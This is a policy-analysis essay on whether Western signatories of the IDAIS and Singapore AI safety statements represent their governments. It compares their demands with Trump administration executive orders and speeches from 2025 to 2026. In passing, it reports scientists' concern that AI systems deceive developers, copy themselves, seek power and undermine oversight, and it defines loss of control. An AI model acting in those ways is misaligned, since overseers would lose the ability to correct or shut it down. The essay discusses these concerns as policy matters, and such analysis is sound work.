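# Western AI safety scientists and their governments' AI policy since 2025

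## Scientists' statements on AI safety and what it means to speak for a government

Since 2023, groups of scientists have issued joint statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some are open letters, such as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A later letter, the subject of Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body* (2026), has signatories from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Other statements come out of small meetings where Western and Chinese scientists draft and sign a text together. Such a text would be a sign that China and the West agree about AI only if the signatories spoke for their governments, and there is good reason to doubt that the Western signatories do.

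Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, an American public university, took a different position from the US government in spring 2026 on whether testing of AI models should be mandatory. In April, he met Chinese and other colleagues in London and signed a statement on AI-enabled attacks. The group wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability above which a model must be tested for dangerous abilities before release. They wanted this "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) published the full text on 27 May in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Six days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most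 capable models, known as frontier models. According to the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the section on this framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

### Official and unofficial diplomacy

Diplomats have terms for meetings like the one in London. Track I is diplomacy between governments. Track II is an unofficial meeting of private experts from rival countries. The names go back to Joseph Montville, an American diplomat. According to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, he called official diplomacy "Track One" in 1980 and so needed another number for everything else. Track 1.5 mixes the two. Officials may attend in a private capacity, or private experts may arrive with something close to instructions from their governments. William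 Perry, a former US Secretary of Defense, thought of Track II as a dialogue among non-officials that fills a gap in the official one, according to *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy* by NCAFP, an American organisation that convenes such talks.

People practised Track II diplomacy before it had that name. In the early 1960s John Burton, a scholar who had been a senior Australian diplomat, ran workshops on a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. Burton thought it useless to invite officials, because they would come to defend a position. He looked instead for "influentials", people close to power who did not take the decisions themselves. They would know official policy without being bound to it, and could carry new ideas back to the people who did decide. The participants' lack of authority is therefore part of the design of Track II.

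Track II talks on AI are attractive because private experts can discuss subjects their governments are not discussing. *Topics for Track IIs*, an IAPS issue brief on talks between Americans and Chinese about advanced AI, lists suitable subjects, including testing methods, lessons from national regulation, and "red lines" (things that AI systems must never do or be built to do). The brief also warns that participants could accidentally reveal how to build dangerous systems, or how far their own country has got in building them.

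Such a meeting often ends in a non-binding consensus statement, which the participants agree on and sign by name. Unlike the signatories of an open letter, they have argued over the wording together, so the statement is somewhat better evidence of what they jointly think. They normally sign as individuals, not on behalf of an employer or a government, and sometimes the text states this. For example, according to a note at the foot of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which scientists from several countries signed, affiliations appear "for identification only" and imply no endorsement by the institution.

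### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The London meeting was the fifth in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Four scientists convened the first: Bengio, of the Université de Montréal; Russell; and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. An organisation called the Safe AI Forum runs the series and, by IDAIS's own account, takes no money from corporate AI labs. The meetings so far:

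- Oxford, October 2023. The participants met at Ditchley Park, shortly before the first government summit on AI safety, and asked for compulsory registration of powerful models.
- Beijing, March 2024. They proposed red lines, including a ban on building systems that can copy themselves autonomously or deceive their creators.
- Venice, September 2024. They called AI safety a "global public good" and urged states to prepare together for emergencies.
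- Shanghai, July 2025. They took up evidence that some AI systems already deceive their developers, and asked for red lines that outsiders can verify.
- London, April 2026. They turned to cyberattacks and biological misuse by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals.

IDAIS names no Western government among its hosts and partners, which are mostly universities, research institutes and foundations. In Beijing, the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. In Shanghai, they again presented their text to senior Chinese officials. In Venice, they presented their statement to a group of policymakers whose countries IDAIS does not name. These accounts come from IDAIS, which organised the events, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. Still, the contacts it describes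 in detail are with Chinese officials, and it gives no comparable account of a session with senior American officials.

### The shared language of 2023 and 2024

When the series began, these scientists and Western governments sounded so alike that hardly anyone had reason to ask whether the scientists spoke for the governments. In the first IDAIS statement, released on 31 October 2023, the scientists warned of "unacceptable risks to humanity" and called for global coordination (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). The next day the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate and share information, according to the Chartered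 Institute of Export & International Trade.

Governments then took similar steps. At the same summit, leading AI companies agreed to let agencies in ten countries and the EU test their next models before and after deployment, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. In Seoul in May 2024, the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy and four Asia-Pacific countries pledged to advance "the science of AI safety" and commended one another's new government-backed institutes (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Canada arranged for its planned institute to swap staff with Britain's and use British computing power (Hemmadi, *AI safety institutes form network*, 2024). Several Western governments were therefore already encouraging AI safety institutes when the scientists met in Venice that September and asked states to do so, among other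 requests in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

The scientists' and governments' statements were closer in wording than in the measures they proposed. At Oxford the scientists had wanted compulsory registration, independent audits, and proof "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system would not cross red lines. The governments at Bletchley had promised cooperation and information-sharing. The disagreement was already public by the Seoul summit, when 25 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that leaders were not doing enough. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) announced the paper and quoted Russell as saying that it called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

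The governments also differed somewhat from each other. Chatham House, a London think tank, judged in *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) that the US, Britain, the EU and Canada all regulated AI by degree of risk, but defined the degrees differently and put different obligations on developers. As for whether Russell spoke for the US government in May 2024, it would be fair to say that he used many of its words but wanted much more than it did.

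### Authority, agreement and influence

Part of the trouble is that "represent" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

In one sense, speaking for a government means having the authority to represent it. An ambassador has this authority because the government has appointed and instructed them, even if they privately think the policy foolish. Whether a scientist has it can be judged from who sent them and in what capacity they signed. A link to a government is not enough. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks that Bengio chairs, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. But the independent experts behind the report had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), so its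 findings are not government positions.

Scientists can also speak for a government in the sense that they agree with it, even if they have no mandate from it. A statement they sign would then give outsiders some evidence of what that government might accept. Checking for agreement means comparing the scientists' statement, point by point, with the government's official texts, its votes and signatures in international forums, and its conduct, since a government can write one thing and do another. The London signatories and the White House, for example, both treated AI-enabled hacking as a serious threat but disagreed about whether the law should require anyone to act on it.

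Broad comparisons of scientists and governments are of limited use. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in UN consultations on AI, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that governments and groups outside government want different things, but the ranking combines all governments, so it doesn't show where any one Western government stands.

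The remaining meaning is that scientists can influence a government even though they cannot commit it. Burton hoped his influentials would do this. It does not require agreement, since people who set out to change a policy usually dislike it. Unofficial talks seem to have produced results in some cases. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), for example, traces the roots of the Iran nuclear deal to Track II. Early assessments on AI have been less optimistic. Nobel laureates and former heads of government joined scientists in a call for red lines in September 2025, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* said the call would probably not change concrete policy, "largely due to American opposition".

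Influence is also the hardest of the three to establish. CIPS complains that many organisers of Track II talks never write down their goals, so nobody can later tell whether they met them. A policy change that follows a statement is weak evidence of influence, because both may have the same cause. The London scientists wrote in April 2026 that frontier models could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Officials in Washington could read the same test results, so June's executive order on AI and cybersecurity is what one would expect whether or not anyone there had read the scientists' statement. To credit the scientists, one would want a traceable channel, such as a meeting, an adviser, or a phrase that turns up in an official draft. A politician quoting a statement is not enough. Chatham House pointed out in 2024 that policymakers can co-opt or reframe "independent"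 expertise for their own ends, in which case the influence runs from policymakers to experts.

### Which government, and when

"The West" is shorthand for governments that often disagree. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain did not (RPC, *Part 4*). Britain does not always follow Washington, though. In July 2026, a month after Trump's order, the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" and called for global rules (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

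Signing the same statement can therefore put a scientist close to one Western government's position and far from another's. It may also be unclear which government is relevant. Russell, for example, holds a British honour and teaches in California. Agreement with a sympathetic government also has limited effect by itself. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, but that it needs the support of the US and China.

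The United States and Britain have both changed governments since they joined the Seoul statement in May 2024, but their signatures remain. The United States joined under Joe Biden. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and called for a new action plan, according to a timeline in the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). By June 2026 the Federal Register had published an order that listed "global AI dominance" among its aims. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is still online, with a notice that it dates from the Sunak Conservative government. In 2025 both countries dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes, which became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States.

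Russell, Bengio, Yao and Zhang signed a statement at Oxford in 2023, and all four signed again in 2026, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms. Both times they wanted binding rules. They and the US government moved further apart mostly because US policy changed, and it has kept changing. On 11 October 2026, according to Reuters, the Trump administration lifted a block it had imposed on American labs giving Britain's AI institute early access to their models for safety testing.

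## Who signed, and in what capacity

A government that wanted to speak through one of these statements would probably send someone to sign it, so the signatories' employers are the first thing to check. Employment can only help show whether signatories had authority to speak for a government, since a professor can agree with a government without working for it. For the Western signatories, the answer to that question is fairly clear.

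### The Shanghai statement

IDAIS lists 32 signatories of the statement from its Shanghai meeting in July 2025. Going by employer rather than nationality, 17 are Western and 15 are Chinese. (So Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, counts as Western.)

| Main affiliation given | Western | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| National government | 0 | 0 |
| Institute under a ministry | 0 | 2 |
| International body | 0 | 0 |
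| Company | 1 | 2 |
| University, research institute or non-profit | 13 | 10 |
| None | 3 | 1 |

IDAIS lists no government job for any Western signatory. It lists nobody as staff of CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, the two bodies whose work is closest to the subject of the statement. Among the Chinese signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry.

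The bottom row could easily include a former official. Fu Ying, for example, was once a Chinese vice foreign minister, but IDAIS gives only her name. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists another of the four, Benjamin Prud'homme, at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. IDAIS gives no details about Dan Baer or Maria Eitel, so the finding covers only 15 of the 17 Western names.

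Three of those 17 work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, and two more, Bengio and Russell, helped to found it. That leaves only 12 Western signatories from outside the group that organises or convenes the meetings.

Russell is a public employee because he teaches at the University of California, but he shouldn't be counted as a government official. The White House can't tell him what to sign, and counting every professor at a public university as an official would make the category useless. It is harder to say whether professors at Chinese public universities are equally free.

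IDAIS also seems to update people's titles after they sign. Under the Beijing statement of March 2024, it lists Gillian Hadfield at Johns Hopkins University, although its own account of that meeting describes her as a University of Toronto professor. It also lists Hinton as a Nobel laureate, though he won the prize months after the statement. Someone who signed while in government and left later might therefore appear without the government job. This matters more for the older lists than for Shanghai's, which has had less time to change.

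Officials can sign IDAIS statements. Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, signed in Venice in 2024, as did Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs Singapore's AI Safety Institute from a university. Karine Perset of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, signed at Oxford in 2023. Most participants from Western governments had already left office, such as Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, is a borderline case because he chaired a European committee on technical standards and sat on an EU expert advisory board but worked for a German engineering association.

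The signatories of the London statement of April 2026 are harder to check. Tsinghua AIR published the full text and reported that scientists and governance experts drafted and signed it together, but it named only the four convenors, all professors. The Safe AI Forum and a research institute at Oxford hosted the meeting at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. None of this suggests an official delegation, but without the other names one can't rule out that an official signed.

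### Officials at the Singapore meetings

Western officials do appear on the contributor lists of another series, the Singapore Consensus reports. These came out of two international meetings on AI safety research that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025 and May 2026. Song and colleagues wrote the first report, and Casper, Mindermann and others (2026) wrote the second, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Each meeting drew on more than 100 people, from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026, and both reports name the contributors with their employers.

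| Employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 0 | 0 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 3 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 1 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 2 | 1 |
| Korea's AI Safety Institute | 2 | 2 |
| India's technology ministry | 0 | 1 |
| CAICT | 0 | 2 |

The table leaves out Singapore, which as host supplied the most officials. It also omits some single names from 2025, including a contributor from an economics ministry (apparently the Dutch one), one from France's AI evaluation institute and one from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The fall in the British number from three to one means little, since many things affect who can travel to a conference.

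Britain, Japan, Korea and the United States each have a government institute for testing AI. People from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes contributed in both 2025 and 2026, but nobody from the American one contributed in either year. The only American official on the 2025 list was Jiahao Chen, of New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation, and the 2026 list had none. The many other American contributors came from universities, companies, think tanks and charities.

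Both reports, however, carry a note that the contributors' views are given "in their individual capacities" and "do not necessarily reflect those of their affiliated organisations", so the contributors' affiliations are not evidence that the British government endorsed the reports while the American government did not. Song and colleagues also describe their list as including "representatives from governments", which seems to contradict the note. They probably used "representatives" loosely, to mean people who work in governments.

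The note that signatories acted in an individual capacity changes very little for a professor, since few people assume that computer scientists are relaying their university's view on AI testing. It matters more for a civil servant. Someone at the UK AI Security Institute presumably needed permission to go to Singapore and appear under the institute's name, so the institute was at least comfortable with being seen there. An official's participation is therefore some evidence of what a government finds acceptable, but it doesn't commit the government to anything in the report.

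The contributors did not necessarily endorse every line. In 2025 a planning committee of eight, all from universities or Mila, wrote a draft, sent it to the participants and revised it over several rounds, aiming to capture "points of broad consensus". The 2026 steering committee had 14 members and one official, Lee Wan Sie of IMDA.

The technical subject probably made it easier for officials to take part. Song and colleagues left policy research out of their scope, and Casper and Mindermann call the 2026 text "not a policy document". It ranks research problems, such as how to test a model that can tell it is being tested. A civil servant can agree that this needs more research without embarrassing a minister. Signing a demand for compulsory testing, as the IDAIS signatories did, is much riskier. The British and EU names in Singapore therefore suggest official interest in the science, but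 are little evidence of whether those governments would support the laws that many of the same scientists want.

### The public calls of autumn 2025

Two larger campaigns in autumn 2025 gathered signatures from well beyond the field of AI safety. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, one of them, Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. It launched with more than 200 prominent signatories, including nine former heads of state or ministers, according to its *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign has since reported more than 300 prominent signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

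Unlike the Shanghai list, this one includes Westerners who were in public office. At least eight were sitting legislators, including three members of the European Parliament, two members of the House of Lords and Scott Wiener, a California state senator who wrote AI safety legislation. One of the members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei, was among the lead negotiators of the EU's AI Act. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists a few people from the executive side of government, such as a board member of Italy's data protection authority, a legal officer at the Italian education ministry, a policy adviser at Switzerland's environment office and an AI manager in the British prison and probation service.

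None of these people could commit a government to a treaty on AI. Legislators, unlike professors, have a public mandate, but it is to vote on laws and criticise ministers, and many sign petitions because their government hasn't acted. Benifei's signature is decent evidence that the red lines appeal to some of the people who made EU law. It doesn't show the EU's position, still less that of the United States, which has no serving federal official among the campaign's featured names.

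The second campaign was a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*, reported its release on 22 October. The signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatures soon after the release. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, later reported almost 65,000. Most signatories are presumably members of the public, so the total is better evidence of the campaign's reach than of any government's position.

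The list is notable for its former American officials. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names two from national security: Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute also counted seven former members of Congress, from both parties. These former officials know how Washington handles dangerous technology, and their signatures make it harder to dismiss the statement as something only computer scientists worry about, though they no longer had any authority to speak for the government.

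Jon Wolfsthal, one of the signers, held his White House post under Obama. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), introduces him as a special assistant to the president and senior director at the National Security Council, which could be misread as his current position. It is less clear whether Don Beyer, a sitting Democratic congressman from Virginia, signed. Mowshowitz puts a supportive comment by Beyer among "comments by signers", but the comment doesn't mention signing, and the institute's summary mentions only former members of Congress. Even if Beyer did sign, he was a member of the opposition party.

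### People with several roles

Bengio is the hardest person to classify. Global Call for AI Red Lines lists four current roles for him: professor at the Université de Montréal, founder and scientific adviser of Mila, co-president of LawZero (a non-profit he set up to develop safer AI) and chair of the International AI Safety Report. Only the last role involves governments. They commissioned the report, and a British government department houses its secretariat. Song and colleagues describe the report as "backed by 33 governments", which readers could wrongly take to mean that 33 governments approved its findings.

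Bengio does not speak for governments when he signs IDAIS statements, though readers might understandably think so because IDAIS prints his chairmanship of the report under his name. The governments left the report's content to him and his colleagues. According to Transformer, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, whereas the IDAIS statements consist largely of recommendations. Any standing he gets from the chair therefore covers only a summary of the evidence. When he asks for compulsory testing or red lines, he is giving his own opinion as a scientist. He has even less claim to speak for Washington, which declined to back the report's 2026 edition.

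The organisers of each list decide which role to print, and they don't always choose the same one. Both Singapore reports list Bengio under Mila alone. They list Max Tegmark as an MIT professor in 2025 and under the Future of Life Institute, which he runs, in 2026. Dan Hendrycks was listed under Elon Musk's company xAI in Singapore in April 2025, but three months later in Shanghai, IDAIS put his charity, the Center for AI Safety, first and called him an adviser to xAI. Moving him to the company row would raise the number of Western company people in the Shanghai table from one to two. The zero for Western governments depends less on this choice, because IDAIS lists no Western signatory with a second job in government, unless one counts Bengio's chairmanship.

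The five lists counted here overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. Bengio and Russell are on all five, which are Shanghai, the two Singapore reports, the red lines call and the superintelligence statement. At least ten of the 17 Western signatories in Shanghai also signed the red lines call. Some of the apparent growth in the number of scientists is therefore the same people signing again. None of the five lists includes a serving US federal official, but because of the overlap this is much weaker evidence than five independent lists would provide.

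### What a list leaves out

Some signatories may advise governments in private. Whether readers learn of this depends on what the organisers ask and what signatories choose to disclose. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published a declaration on AI with an unusually informative list of names. It shows that one signatory, a researcher at Microsoft, sits on the Spanish prime minister's AI council, and that Alondra Nelson used to be acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Most entries on the IDAIS lists give only a job title and an institution, which would not show a regular advisory role. Such a role doesn't allow a scientist to sign for a prime minister, but it might allow them to influence one.

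Most refusals to sign aren't public either, though people occasionally explain them or come close. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter that around 400 researchers published in October 2026. Reuters noted that he blames recent security incidents mainly on engineering failures and doesn't see them as signs of an existential risk. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition of AI Superintelligence* repeats a list of notable absentees from the superintelligence statement, including David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks's absence doesn't prove that he refused, because nobody has shown that the organisers asked him. There is better evidence that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser at the time, opposed the statement. According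 to Mowshowitz, he publicly attacked it as a "Stop AI" letter.

It is similarly unclear why no American officials are listed for Singapore. Washington may have told its staff to stay away, or they may have been too busy. Singapore may not have invited them, perhaps because it expected them to decline. An American official may also have attended and asked not to be named, as the unnamed policymakers at the Venice meeting may have done. Each explanation would imply something different about US policy, but the list is consistent with all of them.

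## What the scientists asked for and what Washington wrote

The United States is a good place to check whether scientists who don't work for the government still agree with it. The Trump administration put its views on AI in writing many times between January 2025 and June 2026. Over the same period, the IDAIS scientists issued two statements, one in Shanghai and one in London. In the second, they singled out the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate.

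### The scientists' demands

In Shanghai, the scientists were worried about AI systems themselves, writing that some already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". According to IDAIS, they wanted governments to require safety assurance from developers through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They wanted countries to agree on global red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted developers to make systems safe by design, instead of adding safeguards to a finished model.

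The scientists had already proposed red lines in Beijing in 2024. Besides self-copying and deception, they wanted to prohibit systems that seek power or improve themselves autonomously, and systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. American officials also worry about weapons and cyberattacks.

In London the scientists wrote mostly about people misusing AI. In the text that Tsinghua AIR published, they forecast that non-state actors with "minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They said frontier models already outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens, and by mid-2025 could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. They listed about a dozen priorities, including hardening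 hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead".

A government concerned mainly with national security would find the London text easier to accept than the Shanghai one, even if its policy had not changed between the two. Some of the agreement in 2026 therefore probably comes from the scientists' choice of subject.

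### The American texts

Seven texts make up most of the American side:

- Executive Order 14179, 23 January 2025. Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models, according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.
- Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit, 11 February 2025. The AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", he told the audience, in the words of The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.
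- The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), 3 June 2025. Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI.
- The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), 23 July 2025. It came out on the second day of the scientists' meeting in Shanghai.
- A speech to the UN Security Council by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI* dates it to 24 September 2025.
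- Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026, on AI and cybersecurity.
- The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), 5 June 2026, on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

These aren't all equally binding. A speech shows an attitude but commits nobody to a particular measure. The Action Plan lists recommended actions that agencies may or may not carry out. Trump's orders and memorandum instruct agencies directly, but none of them places a general duty on AI companies to test their models.

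### The demands compared

The table compares eleven of the scientists' demands with the closest texts the administration had written by June 2026. The verdicts are based only on the wording of those texts, and agencies may have done more or less than the texts provide for.

| Demand | Where | Closest American text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect critical infrastructure | London | Order 14409 | Agreement |
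| Give trusted defenders early access to powerful models | London | Order 14409 | Agreement |
| Build domestic capacity to evaluate models | London | Action Plan, Order 14409 | Agreement |
| Share threat information, including across borders | London | Order 14409, June 2026 memorandum | Partial agreement |
| Make screening of DNA synthesis orders compulsory | London | Action Plan | Partial agreement |
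| Make AI systems safe by design | Shanghai | Action Plan, June 2026 memorandum | Partial agreement |
| Require safety assurance from developers | Shanghai | Commerce statement, Order 14409 | Partial agreement |
| Filter dangerous biological data out of open models' training | London | None | Silence |
| Fix testing and delayed release in a legal compact | London | Order 14409 | Rejection |
| Agree on verifiable global red lines | Shanghai | Kratsios's speech | Rejection |
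| Set up an international coordinating body | Shanghai | Kratsios's speech | Rejection |

The administration's policy was closest to what the scientists asked for on cyberattacks, and furthest from it on international bodies and binding rules for AI developers.

Some of the verdicts depend on how one divides up the demands. Required safety assurance gets partial agreement because the administration wants the tests but not a duty to run them. A reader who thinks the duty is the whole point would call that a rejection. The table might also make the subject of a demand seem a better predictor of the administration's response than it is. The administration refused to make tests of hacking ability compulsory but wanted a compulsory rule about DNA.

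### Cyberattacks

Trump signed the June order about six weeks after the London meeting, and the two texts overlap in some detail. The scientists wanted governments to harden critical systems urgently. In the published order, Trump gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives that bind civilian federal agencies. The department also had to help other operators get defensive tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. He named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which probably can't afford much security.

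The scientists also wanted governments and industry to share information about threats. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators could volunteer to help find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches.

The scientists' proposals and the order match most closely on early access. In London, the scientists proposed that developers let "validated defenders" use a powerful model before everyone else, so that the defenders could fix weaknesses in time. Under the order, developers and the government would together select "trusted partners" to receive a model early, for much the same purpose.

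The scientists and Washington agree less on international cooperation. The scientists called arrangements among the leading AI jurisdictions "essential", and those obviously include China, but Trump's clearinghouse is a domestic body. In the memorandum, he told the State Department to share some findings with allies, but only those about threats from foreign AI. If a Chinese hospital and an American one run the same flawed software, neither June text provides for telling the Chinese one.

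Both sides want the government to be able to test models itself. In the Action Plan, the White House recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons, and that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers to do the work. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) was "particularly excited" about this part of the plan. The June 2026 order went further by requiring the National Security Agency (NSA) to help develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack.

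Washington agrees with what the scientists asked for in London, but secrecy makes the testing less useful for what they asked for in Shanghai. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Other governments have no similar way to get the results, and they could hardly use a classified American benchmark to verify that no one has crossed a red line.

### Biology and open models

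Laboratories can order DNA by post from companies that synthesise it. These companies can screen orders by checking whether the sequence comes from something dangerous and whether the customer is who they claim to be. The scientists in London wanted this screening to be "comprehensive and mandatory", and governments to coordinate on it as an immediate priority.

The White House had recommended something similar nine months earlier. Its Action Plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use DNA synthesis companies with robust screening, and it calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The scientists later used very similar wording when they asked governments for legally required tests of AI models "rather than voluntary commitments alone". The administration seems to have had no general objection to mandatory rules, at least when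 they applied to DNA customers who already took federal money.

The agreement is only partial, because the rule would not cover a private company or an individual buyer with no federal grant. The Action Plan was also only a set of recommendations. The two texts are fairly close on international policy, since the White House called it "essential" to work with allies and partners so that other countries adopt screening too.

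The June 2026 order came closer to what the scientists wanted on cyber misuse than on biological misuse. They wanted graded oversight of AI models with dangerous biological abilities, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and early access to such models for the authorities. CAISI can test for biological risks under voluntary agreements with developers, but the order's early-access framework covers only models that pass a threshold of hacking ability. A model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not be covered.

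The scientists and the White House also disagreed about open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The scientists thought it particularly important to be able to delay the release of these models, because a developer can't take them back afterwards. They also wanted developers to look into removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, one of the few precautions that might still work after release. In the Action Plan, the White House wanted to encourage open models, partly because start-ups, universities and government agencies benefit from them and partly because it hoped American ones would become global standards. It called the decision whether to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer".

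This disagreement falls within the subject on which the two sides otherwise agree most. Many computer scientists would side with the White House on it, since much academic research on AI requires access to a model's weights.

### Testing without compulsion

The order sets out a procedure that is voluntary for developers. The NSA's director, in consultation with other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would be one. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under the order's wording, that period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which would normally be before the public does, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as up to a month before public release.

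The scientists' proposal also starts from a threshold of hacking ability, but crossing it would trigger a test that could delay the release. The order has no provision for a model that does badly. Officials could presumably ask the developer to wait, and the developer could refuse.

Even a voluntary procedure was hard to agree on. Trump was due to sign a similar order on 21 May but postponed the signing because he thought the order might weaken America's technological lead. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The scientists gave no number of days in London, so it is unclear whether they would have found 90 enough. But the administration moved away from their position between May and June.

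The refusal to license AI models is slightly narrower than it looks, because the disclaimer only prevents officials from using the order's section on frontier models to create a licensing system. It doesn't stop Congress from passing a law or affect any powers the government has from other sources. The refusal is still clear enough as a statement of policy, and it is one of the main points of the White House fact sheet that accompanied the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

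The scientists' phrase "legal compact" is also vague. It might mean a treaty, a statute or a contract between a government and a developer. An American lab could sign a contract to submit its models for testing, and the government could enforce it without a licensing system. That might be the most promising compromise between the two texts, but the scientists would presumably want every frontier developer to sign, and the arrangement would then start to resemble the requirement that Trump disclaimed.

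### Red lines and international bodies

Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", NBC News reported in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. In another statement at the UN in 2025, the US government called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and insisted on national sovereignty.

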